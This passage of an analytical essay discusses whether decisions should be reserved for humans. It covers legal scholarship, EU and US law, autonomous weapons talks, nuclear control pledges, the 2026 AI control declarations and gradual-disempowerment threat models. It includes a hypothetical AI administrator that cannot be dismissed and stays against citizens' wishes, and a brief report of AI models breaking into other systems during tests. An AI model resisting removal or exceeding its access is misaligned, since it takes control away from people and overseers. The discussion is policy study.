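Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the most systematic case against the claim that individuals are entitled to a human decision, in an article about decisions that states make in large numbers and have plenty of past data on, such as welfare claims and bail. Because people already design and train the software, Huq argues, a right to a human decision can only mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified someone. Huq also avoids relying on the word "dignity", which the US Supreme Court has used in five different senses, according to a 2011 survey.

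Huq argues that accuracy cannot support a right to a human decision, because machines often make fewer errors than humans on the tasks that both can do. If a machine's errors fall more heavily on one race, that is a serious injustice, but human decisions can produce the same pattern with more errors overall.

Another common complaint is that machines judge people by statistics about others. Huq finds nothing wrong with this in predictions, since governments also rely on statistics when they require seat belts. Huq thinks blame is different, and gives the example of a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, only the friend would have noticed. Punishment based on statistics, like the owner's guess, does not deter anyone, because people face the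 same risk of punishment whether or not they obey the law. Huq regards deterrence as the state's concern and not the individual's. This seems too hasty, since an innocent person surely has an interest in their innocence affecting whether they are punished. But the objection is to the kind of evidence and not to machines, since a machine could use evidence about the individual and a human could rely on statistics.

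Huq takes the effects on society more seriously. Human involvement slows the state down, which may be desirable where the alternative is a rapid increase in drone killings. Machine learning may also give governments and large companies more power over everyone else. Huq doubts that individuals could correct this by each demanding a human decision, because individual consent has done little to protect privacy online. Breaking up concentrations of power would address the problem more directly.

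Huq instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on the article, describes the aim as better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

This case has two limits. First, Huq rejects an entitlement to a human decision that each person could invoke, but accepts that human decisions can be a useful part of institutional design. A legislature could therefore reserve some decisions for humans for the public's sake without disputing most of Huq's reasoning. Second, in 2020, when the usual tools predicted a single number, Huq thought that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component and saw no reason to expect that they could do so effectively in the foreseeable future. Language models now discuss ethical questions at length, and if they come to make such decisions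 well, Huq's technical objection will no longer apply. Anyone who still wanted humans to make them would need one of the moral reasons above.

### Judging the judge by results

Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, rejects the first premise more directly in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposes a contest in which human and AI judges write opinions, which give a court's decision and its reasons. If the software regularly won and its makers could protect it against hacking, he argues, society should in principle accept it as a judge, whether or not anything like human judgment lay behind its opinions. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh said in a lecture that it is hard to see why anyone should prefer judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

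The test measures how persuasive an opinion is, so a model that was more persuasive than accurate might win the contest. Recent experiments make this weakness more worrying, because people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot usually followed its answer even when it was wrong. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* describes three other ways AI judges might prove more accurate, through consensus, comparison and process. But a better test would not settle the dispute with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who would object to an AI judge however good its opinions were.

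Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. That matters if courts depend on public trust, but it is an unstable basis for a permanent rule because public opinion could change. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may eventually demand machine decisions.

### What human decisions can cost

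Supporters of human authority also have to reckon with the harm it does in particular cases. The best-known example is research on bail by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges deciding bail have to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before the trial. According to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's summary of the 2017 working paper, using an algorithm's predictions to choose whom to jail could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% and other crime by 11.1% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by 42% with no increase in missed court dates.

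These figures come from a simulation in which the researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also have had aims that the algorithm ignored. An algorithm also outperformed people in a later experiment, described by Yale Scientific, in which both predicted who would commit another crime. When participants got no feedback on their predictions, as is usual for judges, they were right about violent crime 60% of the time, compared with 89% for the algorithm. One of the researchers cautioned that low rates of reoffending may have inflated the algorithm's figure. If only one person in ten commits another violent crime, a rule that predicts "no" for everyone is right 90% of the time.

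It is hard to see what a defendant gains from a human decision if he stays in jail because a judge misjudged his risk. But an algorithm cannot determine how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify jailing one more person. That is a choice about values, and a legislature or a judge could make it while software ranks the defendants by risk. This would keep much of the software's accuracy and leave the moral question to people.

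In *Automation Rights* (2024), Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that lawmakers consider the risks of machines but overlook those of people. Lobel proposes comparing the two on performance, access, explainability, the ease of tracing failures, the prospects for improvement and legal liability. Where the machine does better, Lobel argues, people should have a right to demand it and organisations should have a duty to use it. In some circumstances, Lobel would have the law prohibit human intervention.

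Trucks are one of Lobel's main examples. A bill that the California legislature passed in 2023 would have required a human safety operator in every self-driving truck. Its supporters said it would protect other road users and the state's 60,000 truckers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a nearly identical bill in 2024. Lobel agrees with the vetoes because a driver who can override the truck may make it less safe. Job losses are a real problem, but Lobel would address them through retraining, taxation and social welfare. Krook cites research that supports the claim about safety, in which Waymo's self-driving cars led to 92% fewer injury claims and 88% fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

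The argument is very strong for driving. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and someone hit by a bad driver gets nothing from the driver's freedom to steer. Huq reports a similar case from Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from the community, the city stopped using software that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Residents could reasonably want a say in whose street came first, but it is hard to see what anyone gained from having people guess where the bad pipes were.

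Lobel's other examples are more mixed. Airliners may fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are on autopilot, but trained pilots remain on board. The child welfare tools Lobel praises help caseworkers investigate but do not replace them. Lobel also lists criminal sentencing, where people disagree about what a sentence is for. A duty to automate works best when people agree on the goal and can measure it.

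In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) dispute the inference that machines would decide better because humans decide badly. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a simple comparison of error rates leaves out. This is a good reason to be careful about what the comparison measures, but it is less relevant to decisions that are not about people, such as how to drive a truck or manage water pipes.

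### The benevolent administrator

A thought experiment can separate the moral question from doubts about performance. Suppose a country hands its public administration and courts to an AI that is always fair, accurate and benevolent. It explains every decision to anyone who asks. Every four years the citizens vote on whether to keep it, and if they vote no, it gives up control.

Most of the practical objections no longer apply. The administrator makes no mistakes for anyone to correct, and it answers every question more patiently than an official would. The people also keep the authority to decide in an important sense, because they have delegated power and can take it back.

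Role-reversibility is still missing, because the administrator never faces its own sentences. Citizens also no longer serve on juries or sit on planning boards, so they can express their views on everything from prisons to parks only through one yes-or-no vote every four years. Elections already bundle issues together, but in an ordinary democracy people can also take part in decisions between elections. How much this matters is open to dispute, since someone waiting for a court date might gladly give up jury service for a correct verdict next week.

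The vote may also become less meaningful. After 40 years, hardly anyone would remember how to manage a hospital budget or decide a custody case. Citizens could still dismiss the administrator, but they would have to replace it with people who had never done the work.

Now suppose that the citizens can never dismiss the administrator. Every decision stays the same, so someone who cares only about outcomes should see no difference, but the citizens now depend on the goodwill of an administrator they used to choose. Krook draws on a tradition in political philosophy that defines a free person as someone who is not subject to another's arbitrary power, so that even a slave with a kind master is unfree.

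The permanent administrator could pose a threat even if it were perfectly benevolent, though a defender might disagree. People's values change, and at some point a majority may want to govern itself, even if it would make more mistakes. An administrator that stayed against their wishes would be putting its own view of their good above theirs, as a guardian does. Real citizens could also never be certain that the administrator was as benevolent as it seemed, so the right to dismiss it protects them if they are wrong about it.

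Whether citizens can really dismiss the administrator matters a great deal. If they can, they lose some participation and may get much better government in return. Once dismissal is impossible, they have lost the authority that made the arrangement theirs. The moral argument for keeping the power to take decisions back is therefore much stronger than the argument for having humans make every decision.

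### The freedom to delegate

Autonomy, the capacity to direct one's own life, is a weaker reason for limiting automation than it first appears, because people also exercise it when they hand choices over. They hire lawyers and let fund managers invest their pensions. If a woman lets an app choose her dinner because she would rather think about her work, a rule that forced her to choose it herself would override her decision about what matters to her.

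Krook regards the loss of autonomy as a harm that no reward can make up for, and draws an analogy with American slavery, whose defenders claimed that enslaved people were happy. Even if that had been true, it would not have justified slavery. The analogy suits an administrator that nobody can dismiss, but not the dinner app, since enslaved people never agreed to their condition and could not leave it, while the woman can delete the app tonight. Krook would reply that many small choices add up until people's lives are "no longer our own to command". That may happen, but the objection is then to the accumulation and the difficulty of getting out again, so a limit on delegation needs a reason beyond autonomy.

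One possible reason to limit delegation to machines is its effect on other people. The law gave caseworkers the power to decide claims for the benefit of claimants and the public, so caseworkers' freedom to delegate their own decisions does not extend to this power, and the legislature may set conditions on handing it to software. The same applies to judges and ministers. Private choices can also affect others, if so many people delegate that the human alternative disappears. But effects on others can also be a reason against human control, for example if people who insist on driving injure far more people than self-driving cars would.

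The other possible reason is that handing decisions to machines may be irreversible. John Stuart Mill, a strong defender of individual liberty, still argued in 1859 that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up every later choice. Most delegation can be reversed, as when a driver who has grown rusty takes lessons. But a country that stops training judges might need decades to replace them, and the people living with the result would have had no vote on the decision to stop.

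Concern about irreversibility supports only a limited rule. A government could let software decide most benefit claims as long as it kept enough experienced caseworkers to take over again, and it could refuse any contract that made a return to human decisions impossible. The concern gives no reason to reserve a decision for humans if they could easily take it back from machines. For criminal punishment, role-reversibility is a separate reason to keep a human judge or jury, and it applies even if handing the decision to a machine would be easy to undo.

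## Decisions already reserved for humans in law and international agreements

Some legal systems already reserve judging for humans. A French law of 1978 bars courts from basing any ruling about a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. In a December 2022 document, China's Supreme People's Court told the country's courts that AI may not rule in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. But it also encouraged them to use AI to find similar cases and draft documents, so a judge may still sign a ruling that software largely wrote.

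### A European right and its exceptions

The European Union has a much wider rule. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision, such as a refusal of housing benefit, has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators can fine a company that breaks this rule up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

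The article has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if an EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not list them. Germany has used the third exception since 2017 to let public authorities fully automate a decision if a law permits it and officials would have had no discretion. This could apply to a welfare agency whose rules require only arithmetic.

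The word "solely" creates another gap, because the article does not apply when a human takes a real part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to accept or reject a customer. By the same reasoning, a score that caseworkers nearly always follow could count as the decision on a benefit claim, even if a caseworker gives the final approval.

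Lawmakers have since moved to loosen the rule. The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new version generally allows software to make significant decisions alone, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. It keeps stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the EU's Article 22 as a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed. A firm could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

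### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use, but it does not give anyone a right to a human decision. High-risk uses include assessing who qualifies for public benefits, screening job applicants, scoring credit and assisting judges. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

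The welfare agency could probably let its software send refusals automatically and still comply, provided a trained official monitored the system and could reverse its decisions. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers who consider this disproportionate may waive it for police and border authorities.

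These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes fall outside the Act.

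### American laws that name the profession

Some US states are more specific about who must decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, reserves the decision itself for humans by allowing only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An insurer may still automate approvals, and it may let software reject a claim for other reasons, such as when the policy doesn't cover the treatment. The law also doesn't apply to the many employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law largely shields their health plans from state insurance rules.

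Illinois passed a similar law for psychotherapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. The law protects people who go to a therapist but does little for those who describe their troubles to a general-purpose chatbot.

Bills that would affect many employers have had less success. In 2025 the California legislature passed a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Governor Newsom vetoed it, as he had the two on self-driving trucks.

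### Life-and-death decisions

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. All 193 member states at the time approved it, so it covers more countries than any of these laws. It says that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. It also calls for a human to make the final determination when a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death. This resembles the argument from irreversibility, but the Recommendation applies it to single decisions, not to a society's gradual loss of people who can make them.

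UNESCO's 2021 recommendation is not binding. It also leaves "as a rule" undefined, so a government could describe a missile defence system that fires by itself, or a car that brakes by itself, as a reasonable exception. The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

### Autonomous weapons

Talks on who should decide to kill in war have gone on for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the convention's group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)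 explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarized it for governments the following week. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that these weapons comply with the law of armed conflict. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

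An earlier draft contained stricter requirements. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) drew attention to two of its provisions. By the ICRC's account, one prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires, and the other required their operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version drops all references to these four qualities, as well as the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes.

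Even the stronger draft would not necessarily have required a person to approve each strike. A commander can control a weapon beforehand by restricting the area, the duration and the kinds of target, and then let it choose within those limits. That may satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, but it doesn't reserve for a human the decision to kill a particular person. States also disagree about who should judge whether control is sufficient. Russia told the September meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, but that each state should choose its own forms and methods. Under that approach, a state could endorse human control without changing anything its army does.

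The convention's review conference, which had to decide what to do with the report, ended on November 21 with a mandate to develop an instrument within two years. In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference president says the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding text "is still open", while the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

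Most governments wanted more than this. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. At the conference itself, about 100 supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which draws on The Guardian, mainly blames Russia for stalling from the first day and describes the American delegates as looking for a compromise. It adds that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred an agreement without legal force.

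Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as countries did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the countries that joined, which might not include those with the most advanced weapons.

Existing humanitarian law requires every army to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions when attacking. These rules restrict attacks but do not require a human to decide on them. If a machine applied them more reliably than soldiers do, the rules would give no reason to keep it from choosing targets. Russia already argues that autonomous weapons can have humanitarian benefits.

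### Petrov and the nuclear promise

The standard example of why humans should decide comes from the Cold War. On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Petrov had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system was also new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for launches.

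The Petrov case shows that a warning system can fail in a way its designers did not foresee, and that a person can notice by using knowledge from outside the system. It cannot show that people are generally better than machines at catching such failures. No attack has ever followed a nuclear alarm, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have the same perfect record as Petrov. Petrov later said that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. If he was right about them, the outcome depended on which officer was on duty as well as on having a human there.

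A computer could also have used Petrov's reasoning. If the chance of a real attack was one in a million each night, and the satellites raised a false alarm one night in 10,000, about 99% of alarms would be false, even if the satellites never missed an attack. Software that took this into account would also have rated the warning as probably false, especially because it showed only five missiles. The Soviet engineers had not built such a check, perhaps because nobody had realized that clouds could cause a false alarm.

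A better argument for having a human in Petrov's position is that wrongly launching is much worse than wrongly waiting. A launch on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, whereas a country that waits during a real attack may lose some missiles on the ground but can still retaliate from submarines. It therefore makes sense to add a slow, independent check, even one no more accurate than the machine, provided the two don't fail in the same way at the same time.

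On November 16, 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. The statement is a one-sentence political commitment that does not define control or provide a way to verify compliance. It does not include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal.

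The promise would not have protected Petrov's role, because he had no authority to launch anything. His task was to inform the people who advised the Soviet leader. A government could replace all such officers with software and still keep the promise as long as a human gave the final order, even if that human had six minutes and only the software's assessment to rely on. The United States had made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which kept a human involved in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. This wording is the better model for a rule because it also covers early warning.

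The United States and China have not turned the Lima sentence into a treaty. In September 2026 the United States proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026). In November, during the weapons conference, the United States said that President Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control of autonomous weapons, Antena 3 reports. Neither step adds to the promise about nuclear use. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October that AI's growing military role was coming at the expense of human judgment, including in the nuclear domain.

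### The declarations of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, world leaders began to apply the phrase "human control" to AI as a whole. They were reacting partly to a series of incidents that summer in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

On September 21, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement at the UN. The full text, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It calls for companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and for governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls for UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards,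 enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The published text has 22 names, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, so the signatories are 20 countries and the Commission. The Greek outlet Infocom reported 22 countries, apparently counting each name as one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later, which may include a late signature, since the statement remained open.

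The United States and China, which lead in AI, did not sign the statement, and neither did Britain, France, Italy or Poland. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds.

Infocom reports that the organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause, although the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace only days before. Støre came closest to such a request in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), where he said the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them. The signed text contains no such condition. Leaving it out probably made the statement easier to sign, and Stubb told Politico he hoped the United States and China would eventually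 join.

France followed in November with its own declaration. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signers to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA said that the text lacks means of enforcement. Two weeks later President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signers, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. That would give the text some force, but no government has yet imposed this requirement.

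UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further at a summit in Barbados on November 23. He asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within the next year, with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The summit's closing appeal was weaker, calling for states to begin discussions on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

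The British plan is the newest and the least developed. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks, independent experts should be able to check them, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The compact has no text yet. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, so an agreement would cover governments that stayed out of the September statement. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that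 Burnham said the world could not wait that long.

"Control" means something different in these declarations than in the Lima statement. Biden and Xi meant that a human makes a particular decision. In the 2026 texts, it means that people can test AI systems, notice failures and intervene. A fully automated welfare agency would be consistent with all the 2026 texts if somebody could inspect its software and switch it off.

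### No limit on the total

States have agreed to keep humans responsible for a few grave decisions, but mostly in texts that do not bind them. The binding rules mainly concern credit, jobs, benefits and medical care, where a court or regulator can enforce them against a company or an agency. Experts' reports and political promises cover killing in war and the use of nuclear weapons.

One reason may be that armies face far more foreign competition than health insurers do. The nuclear promise was probably easier to make than a weapons treaty would be, because leaders already wanted to keep that decision for themselves and hardly ever face it. By contrast, an army that needed human approval for every drone strike could be slower in every battle.

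None of these texts limits the total amount of automation. A country could keep human judges, let only doctors deny care, leave nuclear launches to its president, and automate nearly everything else without breaking any of them. The UN's weapons talks concern one class of machine, and the September statement's capability thresholds would trigger a meeting of states, not a cap on automation. Some campaigners have drafted treaties to limit computing power, but no government has adopted one.

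A few local rules limit the proportion of self-service, each within a single kind of business. Since 2025, Long Beach, California, has required shops to have at least one employee for every three self-checkout stations. In Oregon's more populous counties, a petrol station may not have more self-service pumps than pumps with an attendant. Both rules are easy to enforce because an inspector can count the machines. However, self-service shifts much of the work to customers rather than to machines.

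An overall cap would also need a different legal form. Article 22 relies on individuals who can object to a decision, and California's insurance law relies on patients who have been denied care. If a country's share of automated decisions rose from 60% to 61%, no individual could show that the increase had wronged them. A public body would have to measure the share and enforce the limit, and no existing law or agreement creates a body to do this.

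## Why limits on single domains may not be enough: the gradual loss of human influence

A country could obey every existing rule about human decisions and still reach a point where its people have little say over its future. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen because companies, governments and media firms would each have good reasons to replace people, one task after another. People could lose their influence this way even if no machine deceived them or tried to seize power, as machines do in more familiar stories about losing control of AI.

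### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people control them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that none of them can run without people. Employers have to offer wages that workers will accept, and an idea spreads only if people repeat it.

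States need people in at least two ways. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to stay. It also needs soldiers and police who will follow orders. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' labor and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. A government could then fund itself by taxing automated companies and police its streets with machines. It might still hold elections, but it could ignore the results without fearing a general strike or a mutiny.

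Humans could gradually lose influence even if nobody wants that to happen. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes the likely sequence in *Gradual disempowerment*. A financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders makes more money, and a politician with AI advisers wins more elections. These first users gain power, so their rivals copy them. Later, a company's share price falls when its board overrules its AI, and officials no longer understand the systems that run public services well enough to change them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that once institutions see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step, cutting it is rational.

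Losses in one system can also weaken the others. Companies that employ hardly anyone but pay most of the taxes have strong leverage over a government, and they can pay for media that praise automation. In an online discussion of the argument, a co-author said the most worrying version is a culture in which people come to believe they should hand AI as much power as possible, as fast as possible.

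### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues point to states that depend on oil revenue. The governments of these states have money whether or not their citizens work, so they have less reason to listen to their citizens.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, takes the comparison too far when it states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Venezuela has suffered mass poverty, but Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on subsidies and public jobs for their citizens. Saudis and Omanis cannot, however, vote their rulers out. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose influence than that they would lose income.

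Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one. That supports the advice in *Token Taxes* to pass such taxes early, while governments still have a reason to care what citizens want. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Even the Gulf monarchies need workers, although many of them are foreigners without a vote. No state has ever been able to do without human labour, so the comparison can only suggest what would happen if one could.

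### The production web

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) tell a fictional story about an economy that stops needing people. It begins with software that recommends better business decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all their work, and one company develops a version that writes software, including upgrades to the management program. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. At first, most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, goods become cheaper, and life improves in almost every country. Companies that insist on keeping human workers go out of business because they can't match their competitors' prices.

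The automated companies also prefer to trade with each other, because deals with slower companies take longer. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply everything its members need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a "production web". It still sells cheap goods to people, but it no longer depends on their labour or purchases, so it has no commercial reason to protect them. By the time people agree that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, they rely on those companies for their basic needs. In the best case, shutting the web down leads to decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

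The story is least convincing about the owners. Every company in the web has a board, but the boards are too overwhelmed to tell whether their companies still serve people, and the story gives them no effective way to find out. Critch and Russell do have a real example of automated firms together causing harm that none of them intended. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off US shares within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, which they could no longer easily do in the story.

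The laws and promises that reserve decisions for humans would not prevent a production web. They cover decisions such as sentencing a defendant, denying medical care or launching a missile, but not one automated company's purchase of steel from another.

### From particular decisions to the total

The same problem arises inside government. Suppose ministers order the welfare agency to stop the benefits of everyone who joined a protest. If 2,000 caseworkers have to carry out the order, some will refuse, and others will stall or tell a journalist. Software could do it overnight. Automating this one agency might still be safe, because the ministers would also need police officers, tax inspectors and judges to cooperate. That protection disappears only when software has replaced most of these people.

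An official who assesses each proposal separately could therefore judge each one correctly and still miss the danger. Suppose a country has 1,000 large workplaces, and a general strike can force the government to back down as long as at least 200 of them depend on people. The first 800 can automate and a strike would still work. Once one more automates, a strike would no longer work, even if that workplace is an ordinary bakery. A limit on the total number of automated workplaces might make sense here, even though a rule specific to bakeries would not.

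A cheaper alternative would be to reserve a few powerful roles for humans, for example by requiring human soldiers and police. This would help, since a coup would again need people's cooperation. But a government that needs only 50,000 soldiers has to keep only those soldiers happy, and it can pay them well to control everyone else. If being needed protects people, then it matters how many people are needed and what kind of work they do.

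### Owners and voters

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) begins with the economy. He argues that people would no longer earn wages but would still own the companies and receive the profits, and they could use AI to invest the money as skilfully as any machine. Competition wouldn't force them to let AI systems own property, either, because an investor could let an AI work unsupervised to make as much money as possible and still keep the proceeds.

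Davidson accepts that wealth and power could end up in very few hands. But if AI systems do what people want, he sees no reason why the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power too. They could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and they would be few enough to agree to change course. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

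In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that owners would be safe. Mowshowitz argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, the ones that pursue the highest returns will end up with all of it, and that it is unclear why anyone would keep respecting human property rights indefinitely. Kulveit made a similar point in reply to Davidson, saying that property seems secure in Britain or the United States because the state enforces the rules, so people who live on capital rely heavily on the state. Davidson answered that property already depends completely on the state. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses their pension might starve.

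Kulveit also doubts that formal authority will continue to bring real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has almost no say in what it collects or how the government spends it. Voters could end up in the same position, with ministers acting in their name on advice that nobody can check. Another participant in the discussion objected that the English kings' loss of power looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. This is a fair objection to the example, but part of the history supports Kulveit. Parliament could defy the kings because they needed taxes that it could refuse to grant.

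Pensioners are a better example for Davidson's side. Most do no paid work, yet they are among the most influential voters in many democracies, which means people can have influence without being needed as individuals. But pensioners vote in states that still need many other people, so their example doesn't show whether elections would work in a state that needed almost nobody.

Davidson's version of the future would still be bad for most people, who would lose their influence to a small elite instead of to machines. But it changes which remedies look best. If the danger is that a few people will own everything, a government might do more good by spreading the ownership of AI companies more widely than by keeping people in jobs that machines could do.

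### AI that represents each person

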